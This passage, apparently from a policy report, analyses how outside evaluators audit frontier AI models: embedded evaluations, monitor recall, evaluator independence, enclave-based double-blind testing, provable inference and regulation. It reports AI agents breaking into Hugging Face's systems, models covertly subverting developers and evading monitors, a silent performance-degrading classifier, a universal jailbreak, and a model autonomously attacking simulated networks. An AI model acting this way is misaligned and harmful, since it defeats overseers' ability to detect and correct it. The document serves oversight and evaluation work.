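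The companies disputed parts of the account. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could disclose large cuts. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. But it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked.

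Anthropic's reason for reviewing new firms' reports has some merit. A newcomer might mistake a model's behaviour in a practice environment for an attack on a real system, and report a false positive that Anthropic's staff could have corrected quickly. But the staff could make that correction by commenting on a draft. A right of approval also lets the company block correct findings.

A developer's comments can change a report even when the evaluators have the final say. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident in August. They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand logs of the agents' actions. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that the two groups changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after OpenAI commented on it. The groups also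 stated that, apart from the exclusions they identified, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions.

Those changes may have improved the report, but readers can't tell without the earlier draft. Emphasis can matter a good deal. "The monitors missed three attempts in ten" sounds like a warning and "the monitors caught seven attempts in ten" doesn't, though the result is the same.

By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both accepted that at least some evaluators could publish their own conclusions. The terms still differ from what the open letter asks for:

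| | What the company may remove | What evaluators may tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Material that threatens critical interests, within a limited time | Their methods, findings, access and terms |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect the conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic | Non-public details | Whether a finding depends significantly on redacted evidence |

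An unusual rule in Apollo's terms lets it publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, for example, Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this or look for a two-week gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

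The rule guards against false positives, since an engineer can misremember. It also creates false negatives whenever the engineer is right but no record survives. The right to disclose a refusal reduces this problem, because a company that often refused would look evasive.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lets OpenAI ask evaluators to delay publication. OpenAI's September principles, as described in Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), include time to fix problems before they become public. Security researchers also give software companies time to fix flaws before publishing them. But a software flaw usually harms users only after an attacker finds it, whereas a model that misbehaves inside the company may already be doing damage. A delay also makes it easier to release the model before the public learns what the evaluators found.

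### Testing a claim step by step

A right to publish is more useful if evaluators have something definite to report. In its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that they try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. The principles concern scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. The OpenAI pilot shows how the design works in practice:

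1. The developer states a claim that could turn out to be false. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make before continuing to develop its models. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so, it never tried during internal use, and someone would have detected the reasoning behind an attempt.
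2. The evaluator looks for evidence for and against each claim. For the first stage at OpenAI, this includes training data, versions of the model saved during training, existing test results, and records of what the monitors flagged. Apollo can question OpenAI's researchers and run its own tests.
3. The evaluator publishes the result. Apollo plans one report on what training rewarded and another on the remaining claims. Each will explain the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions that Apollo could not assess.

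Asking evaluators to test a claim with fixed wording is better than asking them to look around and say whether they are worried. If Apollo finds one clear attempt at subversion during internal use, the claim that there were none is false, however well the model did on other tests. Fixed wording also makes it harder for the developer to switch to a weaker claim after seeing the evidence.

Some of the claims are harder to test than others. Showing that a model never attempted subversion would require detecting every attempt in a huge number of records, so that claim is only as reliable as the claim that monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

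Suppose a company's staff have run its AI agents ten million times, and the agents attempted subversion in 20 of those runs. A monitor that catches 80% of the attempts and wrongly flags one innocent run in 1,000 would raise 16 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If evaluators have time to read only 500 alarms chosen at random, there is a 44% chance that none of those alarms is correct, in which case the evaluators could honestly report that they had found no attempts.

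Evaluators can measure the monitor's recall by planting examples of subversive reasoning, but a capable model that was trying to hide its reasoning might make it much subtler than these examples.

### Error rates, failed tests and full lists

None of the open letter's five conditions specifically requires evaluators to publish error rates, tests that did not work, or a complete list of the tests they ran. The signatories ask for transparency about "methods and findings", which a conscientious evaluator might take to include all three. The parts of AEF-1 that critics have examined concern ownership, employment and other ties. Apollo's promise to list the questions it could not assess comes closest to such disclosure, because it would reveal at least some of the gaps.

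Clean results are hard to interpret without a full list of the tests that were run. Suppose a model has a dangerous tendency, and each of several independent tests has a 50% chance of detecting it. If evaluators run three tests, there is a 12.5% chance that all three come out clean. If they run ten, there is about a 95% chance that at least three come out clean, and the public might see only those three. Three clean results are therefore fairly good evidence that the model lacks the tendency if evaluators ran only three tests, but almost worthless if someone picked them from ten.

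Published results can be selective without anyone being dishonest. An evaluator may drop a test because it gave confusing results, or a company may redact one because it would reveal how a model works. Apollo's terms forbid OpenAI to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but a redaction made for a good reason can also hide an unfavourable finding from readers. It is therefore valuable that Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

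A full list also protects companies from exaggerated findings. If evaluators run 20 tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A report that describes only that alarm would make the model look dangerous.

Evaluators could agree on a list of tests with the company before starting, then publish the outcome of every test, including any that broke. They could also report how many planted cases each detector caught and how many harmless cases it flagged. Most of this information is counts, which give competitors little to copy. If a test's name would reveal a secret, evaluators could still list it as "redacted test, no problem found".

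### How independent are the evaluators?

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest checks have large gaps. One question on the checklist is whether staff working on an evaluation "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the company last month, or who is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about past interests too. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

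Such cases have occurred. Bak-Coleman notes that one member of METR's team was in talks about a job at Anthropic while the team was assessing how fast the company's research was accelerating. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's report on four companies, including OpenAI, but the checklist did not mention the previous job. A co-author of Transluce's evaluation of GPT-4o had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the same model's system card.

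AEF-1 also prohibits a company from controlling the organisation that evaluates it, but doesn't expressly prohibit control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the assessment to go ahead. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz, but Goodfire reportedly turned it down.

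Bak-Coleman's most serious objection is that a company chooses its evaluators and may not invite back one whose report embarrasses it. Losing access could end a small organisation's main line of work, so its staff have a reason to be gentle with the company even if they own no shares and want no job there. Disclosure forms cannot remove this pressure, because the company still controls access.

The pressure could bias the results even if no evaluator changed their judgment. Suppose a company admits ten evaluators, five strict and five lenient, and renews only those whose reports it liked. Within a few years, most of the remaining evaluators would be lenient, although none of them had softened a finding. They would also have the most experience with the company's systems, so they would look like the best qualified.

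The criticism shows that conflicts can get past the checklist, but not that any particular finding was wrong. Outsiders learned of the job talks because METR disclosed them. The same assessment criticised Anthropic for a public statement that made its research speed-up sound smaller than its private estimate did. That is some evidence that METR wasn't protecting Anthropic, though a single case can't rule out a more general leniency.

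Evaluators also face suspicion of the opposite bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. Such ties might make an evaluator too quick to report a danger, whereas the hope of a job at the company might make the same person too slow. The two biases won't reliably cancel out, and published error rates would help readers notice either one.

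Apollo Research already excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. OpenAI's protocols for the new assessments cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which restrict moves between jobs. The open letter calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and for several evaluators at each company, so that one lenient group could not easily hide a problem.

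Financial rules don't cover every tie between an evaluator and a developer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which included testing training methods meant to prevent scheming. That work gives Apollo useful experience, but researchers may find it harder to conclude that a method they helped test has failed. A second evaluator that wasn't involved in the earlier work could check Apollo's conclusions about those methods.

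Protecting evaluators from losing future access is harder. The letter's signatories want companies not to retaliate, but a company that drops an evaluator can always say it wanted different expertise. Fixed terms of several years would help, as would having someone other than the company choose the evaluators. A legal duty to admit evaluators would remove some of the company's leverage, but only if the company could not decide which ones to admit.

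### Whether anyone has to act

Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions about AI development. The open letter proposes letting evaluators communicate directly with the company's board, and Charnock and colleagues want clear procedures for passing on urgent concerns. The board could still decide to continue after hearing a warning, and the letter does not propose giving evaluators the power to stop a training run.

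Suppose Apollo discovers in its second month at OpenAI that a monitor misses half of the planted examples of subversive reasoning. It can tell OpenAI at once, and OpenAI may fix the monitor within days. If OpenAI decides to wait, Apollo can only apply pressure through its public report. That report could be months away if Apollo needs the full four months and OpenAI then asks for a delay. Quarterly reports, with a short deadline for publishing serious findings, would give the public a chance to respond while the company was still using the model.

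## Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluation pilot

An evaluator who tests a company's model usually has to reveal the questions to the company. Questions sent through the company's service reach its servers as readable text, and they could end up in the next model's training data, on purpose or by accident. The evaluator could instead ask for a copy of the model's weights and run the test on its own computers, but then the company would have to trust the evaluator not to leak a valuable asset. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partner organisations announced a test that kept the questions secret from the company and the weights secret from the evaluator.

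A model that has trained on a safety test's questions can pass the test without becoming safer. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of the dangerous requests in a 1,000-question test. If 400 of the questions leak into its training and it learns to refuse only those, it will give 60 harmful answers instead of 100, and its measured rate will fall to 6%. It will respond to every other dangerous request as before. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026), the pilot's technical report, cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. A company can promise by contract not to record an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator has to trust that promise, and the company could still record the questions by accident.

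### The pilot step by step

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the project on 27 August. Two evaluators, one after the other, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive Google model from 2025. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by the nonprofit OpenMined, reports that the auditing institute AVERI used unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks, and that Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions. OpenMined supplied PySyft, the open-source software that coordinated the tests.

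The MLCommons questions came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore questions were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

Both tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The enclave was in Google's cloud and used one NVIDIA H100 chip. Trask and colleagues describe the general procedure:

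1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator prepares the questions and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed report on the software it is running and checks that it matches what they agreed.
4. Each side uploads its material through an encrypted connection, and can black out secret parts of its code.
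5. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The enclave puts the questions to the model and sends the result to one side or both, as they chose when they submitted the code.

In its own test, AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff graded them. Neither evaluator saw the model weights, and Google did not see the questions or answers.

The pilot showed that the procedure can work with real secrets on both sides. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AISI had used only public material: GPT-2 (an old, very small model) and five rows of a biology dataset.

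The public learned nothing from the pilot about how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is. Isaac and colleagues referred readers to the technical report for the findings, but in that report Trask and colleagues give no scores and don't state how many questions the evaluators asked. Half of the report's 30 authors are affiliated with Google and the rest with its partners, so Google and its evaluators wrote the report together.

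### How an enclave proves which program it is running

The owner of an ordinary computer can read anything in its memory and can run a different program from the one a customer asked for. An enclave is meant to prevent both. Its processor creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. The key encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so a technician who examined the memory would find only scrambled data.

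Attestation, the proof of which program is running, starts at the factory. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip for signing messages, and publishes a certificate that lets anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, each layer of software takes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is the same kind of digital fingerprint that Anthropic publishes for its hidden vulnerability reports. The chip then signs the full list of hashes.

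The evaluator includes a random number in the request for this list, so that the machine can't send back an old report. The evaluator then checks the signature and compares the hashes with ones calculated from the published source code, which won't match if anyone has changed the program.

The comparison works only if the source code is public and every build produces an identical file. Otherwise the hash shows only that the enclave is running some fixed program, not which one.

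Two millionaires could use an enclave to learn which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They would both read a short program that compares two numbers, confirm that the enclave was running it, and send in their balances. An AI test is harder because the code may contain trade secrets. PySyft lets hidden sections of the code use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator then doesn't know what the hidden code calculates but can be fairly sure that it isn't copying the questions.

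### What AVERI took on trust

The pilot did not fully achieve this design. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source operations would have taken Google too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code, and the approved list did not cover the parts it could not inspect. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also cannot reproduce the exact operating system that ran in the enclave, because building it requires private signing keys.

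| What AVERI needed to know | What it relied on |
|---|---|
| Is the hardware genuine? | Intel, which made the processor, and NVIDIA |
| Is the enclave running the agreed software? | A report that Google's own services signed and verified |
| Could Google's code copy the questions? | Inspection of some of the code, and Google's word for the rest |
| Is this the model that customers use? | Google's word |

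Enclaves are usually trusted because the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to conspire to cheat. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test. There is no sign that Google tried to copy the questions, and its model server used a communication channel internal to the machine. But Isaac and colleagues' statement that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is stronger than these arrangements justify. Running the enclave in another company's cloud, with code that AVERI could inspect fully, would come much closer to justifying it.

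The method also has to work for much larger models. In January, Brundage and colleagues wrote that such tests would have to become significantly more efficient to be practical for leading models. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at under 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles. However, they used a single chip. The largest models need many chips with encrypted connections between them, and nobody has yet shown that a double-blind test works at that scale.

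Even at its present scale, the approach could help test small systems such as safeguard classifiers. Anthropic tested its nuclear classifier on synthetic conversations partly because the NNSA could not share classified information. In an enclave, the NNSA could have tested the classifier on realistic classified examples without showing them to Anthropic, if the agency's security rules allowed such material on the machine.

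### Is it double-blind?

The AI researcher Stella Biderman objected that the pilot was not "double-blind" in the scientific sense. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received the drug, so their expectations can't influence the results. Andrew Trask, the technical report's lead author, and his co-authors use the term to mean that the developer can't see the test and the evaluator can't see the weights.

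Biderman is right about the usual meaning of "double-blind", and the difference can affect error rates. AVERI's graders knew that the answers came from a Google model. A grader who expected the model to be unsafe might mark a borderline answer as harmful, which would be a false positive, and a grader who wanted to work with Google again might mark it as harmless. To prevent this, an evaluator could put the same questions to several models and shuffle the answers before grading.

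Secrecy also makes grading errors harder to correct. A developer who can read the answers can point out that an evaluator has mistaken a bath bomb recipe for instructions to make a bomb, but Google could not see the answers. A reviewer trusted by both sides could look for such errors by regrading random samples of the flagged answers and the ones that passed.

### Proving which model answered

AVERI could not confirm that it had tested the model that Google's customers use. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in enclaves, explains that attestation mainly covers the software present when the machine starts. Google sent the weights into the enclave during setup, so attestation did not necessarily cover them. A developer could supply a more cautious version for the test and sell a different one. Nothing suggests that Google did this, but Trask and colleagues describe no check that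 would have caught it.

Some companies that host other developers' models substitute different ones. A host can save money by running a smaller or compressed model under the same name. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, in which 11 gave answers that did not statistically match those from Meta's published weights.

In November 2026, Anthropic published a prototype called FlashProve that could expose such a switch. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that the provider first commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each response. The commitment works like a fingerprint of the weights but doesn't reveal them. An evaluator could record the fingerprint during a test, and customers could later check their own answers against it. Matching proofs would show that the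 same weights produced both sets of answers.

An enclave's proof depends on the chip maker, whereas FlashProve's depends on mathematics, but it costs far more computing power. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives figures for a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once per roughly 16 million requests |
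| Proving an answer | About 72 times the computing power of ordinary use, or 94 times at the heaviest load |
| Checking a proof for a 1,024-token request | About 17 to 21 seconds, with a file of about 19 megabytes |

No company will prove every answer at 72 times the normal cost, but proving a random sample may be enough. Suppose a provider secretly uses another model for 1% of its answers, and an auditor demands proofs of 300 answers chosen at random. The auditor has a 95% chance of picking at least one that the provider can't prove. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to the provider's computing costs. This would work only if the provider could produce proofs for answers it had already sent and could not predict which ones the auditor would choose.

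*Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that FlashProve is still a research project, with no plans for Anthropic or any other company to deploy it. The team verified the protocol's security properties with a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, but does not promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match.

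Tinfoil already sells a cheaper, hardware-based version that lets customers check, for every request, that an enclave is using the weights the company committed to. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs have also studied enclaves as a way to protect users' data and Anthropic's weights.

Even a perfect proof about the weights would leave out part of what customers use. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* gives the example of Claude Fable 5, whose system card disclosed in June 2026 that a classifier would silently make the model perform worse if it detected work on developing leading AI models. An evaluator who tested the weights without that classifier would overestimate how well the model performs for customers doing such work. The fingerprint would therefore also have to cover the classifiers and any hidden instructions.

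### Hidden questions and selective reporting

Hidden questions make it much harder for a developer to tailor a model to a test, but the developer can still choose which results to publish. Trask and colleagues mention a leading developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. Suppose 27 versions each give harmful answers to 10% of dangerous requests, and the developer runs all of them on a hidden test of 1,000 such requests. By luck alone, the best version will probably score about 8%, and the developer could publish that score without having seen the questions.

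The evaluator would at least know that there had been 27 attempts, because nobody else has the questions. With a public test, a developer can try as many versions as it likes in private. But readers benefit only if the evaluator is free to disclose the number of attempts.

The enclave lets the parties decide in advance who receives the result, and they could decide that only the developer does. Either side can refuse to approve the code, and the side that started the enclave can switch it off before the test finishes. None of this would leave a public trace unless the other side disclosed it.

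As with embedded evaluations, complete results would appear only if both sides agreed before the first run to report every run, including any that either side stopped. They could also announce the model's fingerprint in advance and have the approved program send the score to both sides at once, so neither could withhold it from the other.

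## Access through governments, law and protection for researchers

Google could have declined the double-blind pilot, and companies can decline most government testing. Neither AISI in Britain nor CAISI in the United States can legally force a company to hand over an unreleased model. European law goes further, and a bill in Congress would too. Researchers who have no agreement with a developer may break the rules of their account by testing a model.

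### Testing by agreement

AISI points out that a state-backed evaluator can use national security expertise when it designs tests, which few private evaluators can match.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on government review of powerful models before release. Fortune (2026) describes the plan as a voluntary collaboration with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to PPC Land, the signed order cut the review period from the 90 days proposed in a draft to 30. In August, officials and companies agreed on a voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government has kept the framework private, so outsiders can't check what American testers may ask for or publish.

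Even a cooperative company can release a model before the testers have finished. When AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for requests about cyberattacks. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test that version. OpenAI released the model anyway.

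OpenAI's statement may well be true, but it covers only jailbreaks that somebody had already found. AISI's experts might have found another in six more hours. OpenAI had no obligation to wait for them or to follow their advice.

### The British test of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* shows how a government test can add to a company's claims. AISI first gave the model "capture the flag" exercises. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

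AISI then tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems.

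AISI later tested a newer version of the model:

| Simulated attack | First published test | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Not completed | 3 of 10 attempts |

The successes are unlikely to be false positives, because the model either takes over the network or it doesn't. The success rates are much less certain. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance about 37% of the time.

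Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower was weak evidence that it could not attack industrial systems. AISI noted at the time that the model got stuck in the office part of the network. AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. The newer version succeeded three times, which confirmed that the first result was a poor guide to what the model would soon be able to do.

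Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that two versions were called Mythos Preview. Some early benchmarks used an internal version with hacking ability close to GPT-5.5's, while the partners in Project Glasswing received a much stronger one. People comparing published results could therefore disagree about "Mythos Preview" even though each was right about a different version. A published fingerprint of the weights would have prevented this confusion.

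AISI also described how the simulations differed from real attacks. The model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending. Much of the usual security software was missing, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had network access, but AISI could not say how the model would perform against strong defences. AISI plans to add active monitoring to later simulations.

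The test supports Anthropic's claim that the model is a capable attacker. AISI did not check the claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in real software, because it did not review the reports of those flaws or count how many were false.

### The EU Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm must evaluate those models and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how a company can show compliance. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

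Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model. After release, they also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards.

Before putting the model on the market, the company sends a report to the European Commission's AI Office. The report explains the evaluations and their results, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also includes or links to any available reports from the outside evaluators. The public may get only a summary, without information that would weaken the safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

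Random samples protect well against cherry-picking, but five are too few to measure an error rate. If an automated grader graded 10% of a model's answers incorrectly, there would be a 59% chance that the five samples included none of those errors.

One of the Code's two exemptions from outside evaluation before release applies if a company cannot find qualified evaluators despite a proper search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

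The other exemption covers a model that is at least as safe as one that has gone through the full process. The company can support this claim partly with quick benchmarks on which the new model scores no higher than the old one. If those benchmarks miss a new dangerous ability, the company can skip the outside evaluation that might have found it. AISI's tiered testing has the same weakness.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, and it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

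These powers let the Commission require access, which AISI cannot do, but they do not guarantee that the public will see the results.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also known as H.R. 9925, would create similar duties in American law. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains. Larger companies would face additional checks:

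| Developer | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Any covered developer | Publish a report with each new model, including its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part |
| More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that the company follows it |
| More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier to assess whether the safety measures are adequate |

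A company could pass the yearly audit by promising to run one weak test and then running it. The licensed verifier would have to judge whether the promise was good enough, and would also examine risks from models the company uses only internally.

Verifiers would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, they would send a report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not remove unwelcome passages before the government read them. The company could redact the public version for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security.

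Those grounds are broad enough to cover much of what Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment. But a company would have to describe and justify each redaction, and federal officials or participating state attorneys general could challenge one as too broad. A Commerce Department official would then make the decision, which Anthropic now makes itself.

The bill would also give verifiers a reason to look hard for danger. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to pose unacceptable risk, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix. It would face no equivalent penalty specifically for false alarms. But the company would choose its verifier from the licensed ones, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient. The bill leaves the details of the conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department.

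Companies would have to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control of a model, within 72 hours. That could matter for cases like the break-in to Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents. According to Goyal and colleagues, the incident did not trigger California's reporting law, which defines such incidents narrowly. The only outside investigation was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, and the investigators could not query the main model involved.

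None of this is law yet. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that six members from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July and that the House referred it to two committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that no AI bill that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals.

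### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole process.

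According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the outside auditor must assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This task is useful, but an auditor could do it thoroughly, by planting examples of misbehaviour and counting how many the monitors catch, or minimally, by confirming that the monitors were switched on.

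The auditor reports to the directors' committee, and published accounts of the accord mention no duty to inform the public. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

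### Whether any of them requires error rates

The Code, the bill and the accord all leave false-positive and false-negative rates off the list of things that companies or evaluators must report.

| | Legal force | Who receives the outside evaluator's report | What comes closest to an error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Voluntary, but supports compliance with a binding law | AI Office; the public may get a summary | Five random samples from each relevant evaluation |
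| FRONTIER Act | None unless Congress passes it | Commerce Department and the company; the public gets a redacted copy | Methods, limitations and weaknesses found |
| White House accord | None | A committee of the company's board | A judgment on whether the controls work |

The omission would be easiest to correct in the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require prospective verifiers to submit their methods and metrics for approval, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for assessments. Without any change to the bill, the department could therefore require every verifier to report how many planted problems its tests caught and how many harmless cases they flagged.

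The bill would also forbid a developer from knowingly conveying "a false impression" in the report that accompanies a new model, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A literally accurate statement could therefore still break the rule. If such a report had included Anthropic's claim that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", a regulator could have asked whether readers would have guessed that the private estimate was 1.97.

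### The Workado order

American consumer law already applies to some claims about error rates. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and in 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found that the detector was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text. Its model had been trained to classify academic writing, although Workado said it had trained the model on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

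Accuracy is the share of all cases that a detector gets right, so it combines false accusations and missed AI-written texts, which a teacher would need to know separately. Suppose half the texts in a test are AI-written and the detector is right on 53% of all the texts. It might catch every AI-written text and wrongly accuse 94% of human writers, or it might accuse no human writers and catch only 6% of the AI-written texts.

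Even an accurate 98% figure would have needed explaining. If 50 of 1,000 student essays were AI-written and the detector correctly classified 98% of both the AI-written and the human-written essays, it would flag 49 AI-written essays and 19 human-written ones. More than a quarter of the flagged essays would be false positives.

The FTC finalized its settlement with Workado in August 2025. The company may no longer make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, notify affected customers and send the FTC regular compliance reports. The order does not require it to publish separate rates for false accusations and missed AI text.

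The same law could apply to a large AI developer. If a company advertised a vulnerability scanner as having a "true positive rate" of 94%, the FTC could demand the data behind the figure, which an outside researcher cannot do, and ask whether customers would mistake precision for recall.

FTC enforcement works best when a company makes a specific claim to customers that somebody can test. The FTC has much less to act on when a developer publishes no error rate, unless the omission makes another claim misleading. The FTC also acts after the product is on sale, and consumer law does not give outsiders access to unreleased models, so enforcement would be a poor way to discover that a model had learned to deceive its developers.

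### Researchers without a contract

Independent researchers can measure some error rates on their own. The unnamed tester who sent 120 exam questions to Claude Fable 5 counted false alarms using an ordinary account. Counting false negatives is riskier, because the tester has to send harmful requests and see which ones get through. Developers' terms of service generally forbid this, and a company that notices may close the account. These terms therefore make it easier to measure how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests than how often it misses harmful ones.

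In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for good-faith safety research. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting problems responsibly. Without this promise, American researchers risk claims under laws against hacking and bypassing digital locks. Under a technical safe harbour, the company promises not to suspend good-faith researchers' accounts, or at least gives them a fair way to appeal.

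When Longpre and colleagues wrote, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already protected some kinds of security research, but Anthropic and Meta kept sole discretion to decide who was acting in good faith. That makes the protection least reliable when a researcher has found something embarrassing to the company. In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt, and applied it to its own products.

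Signatories to the EU Code promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the outside evaluators who receive access after a model's release. The evaluators must avoid misusing personal data, disrupting the service or endangering the public, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication for at most 30 business days. This promise is stronger than a promise not to sue, but it does not cover everyone with an account.

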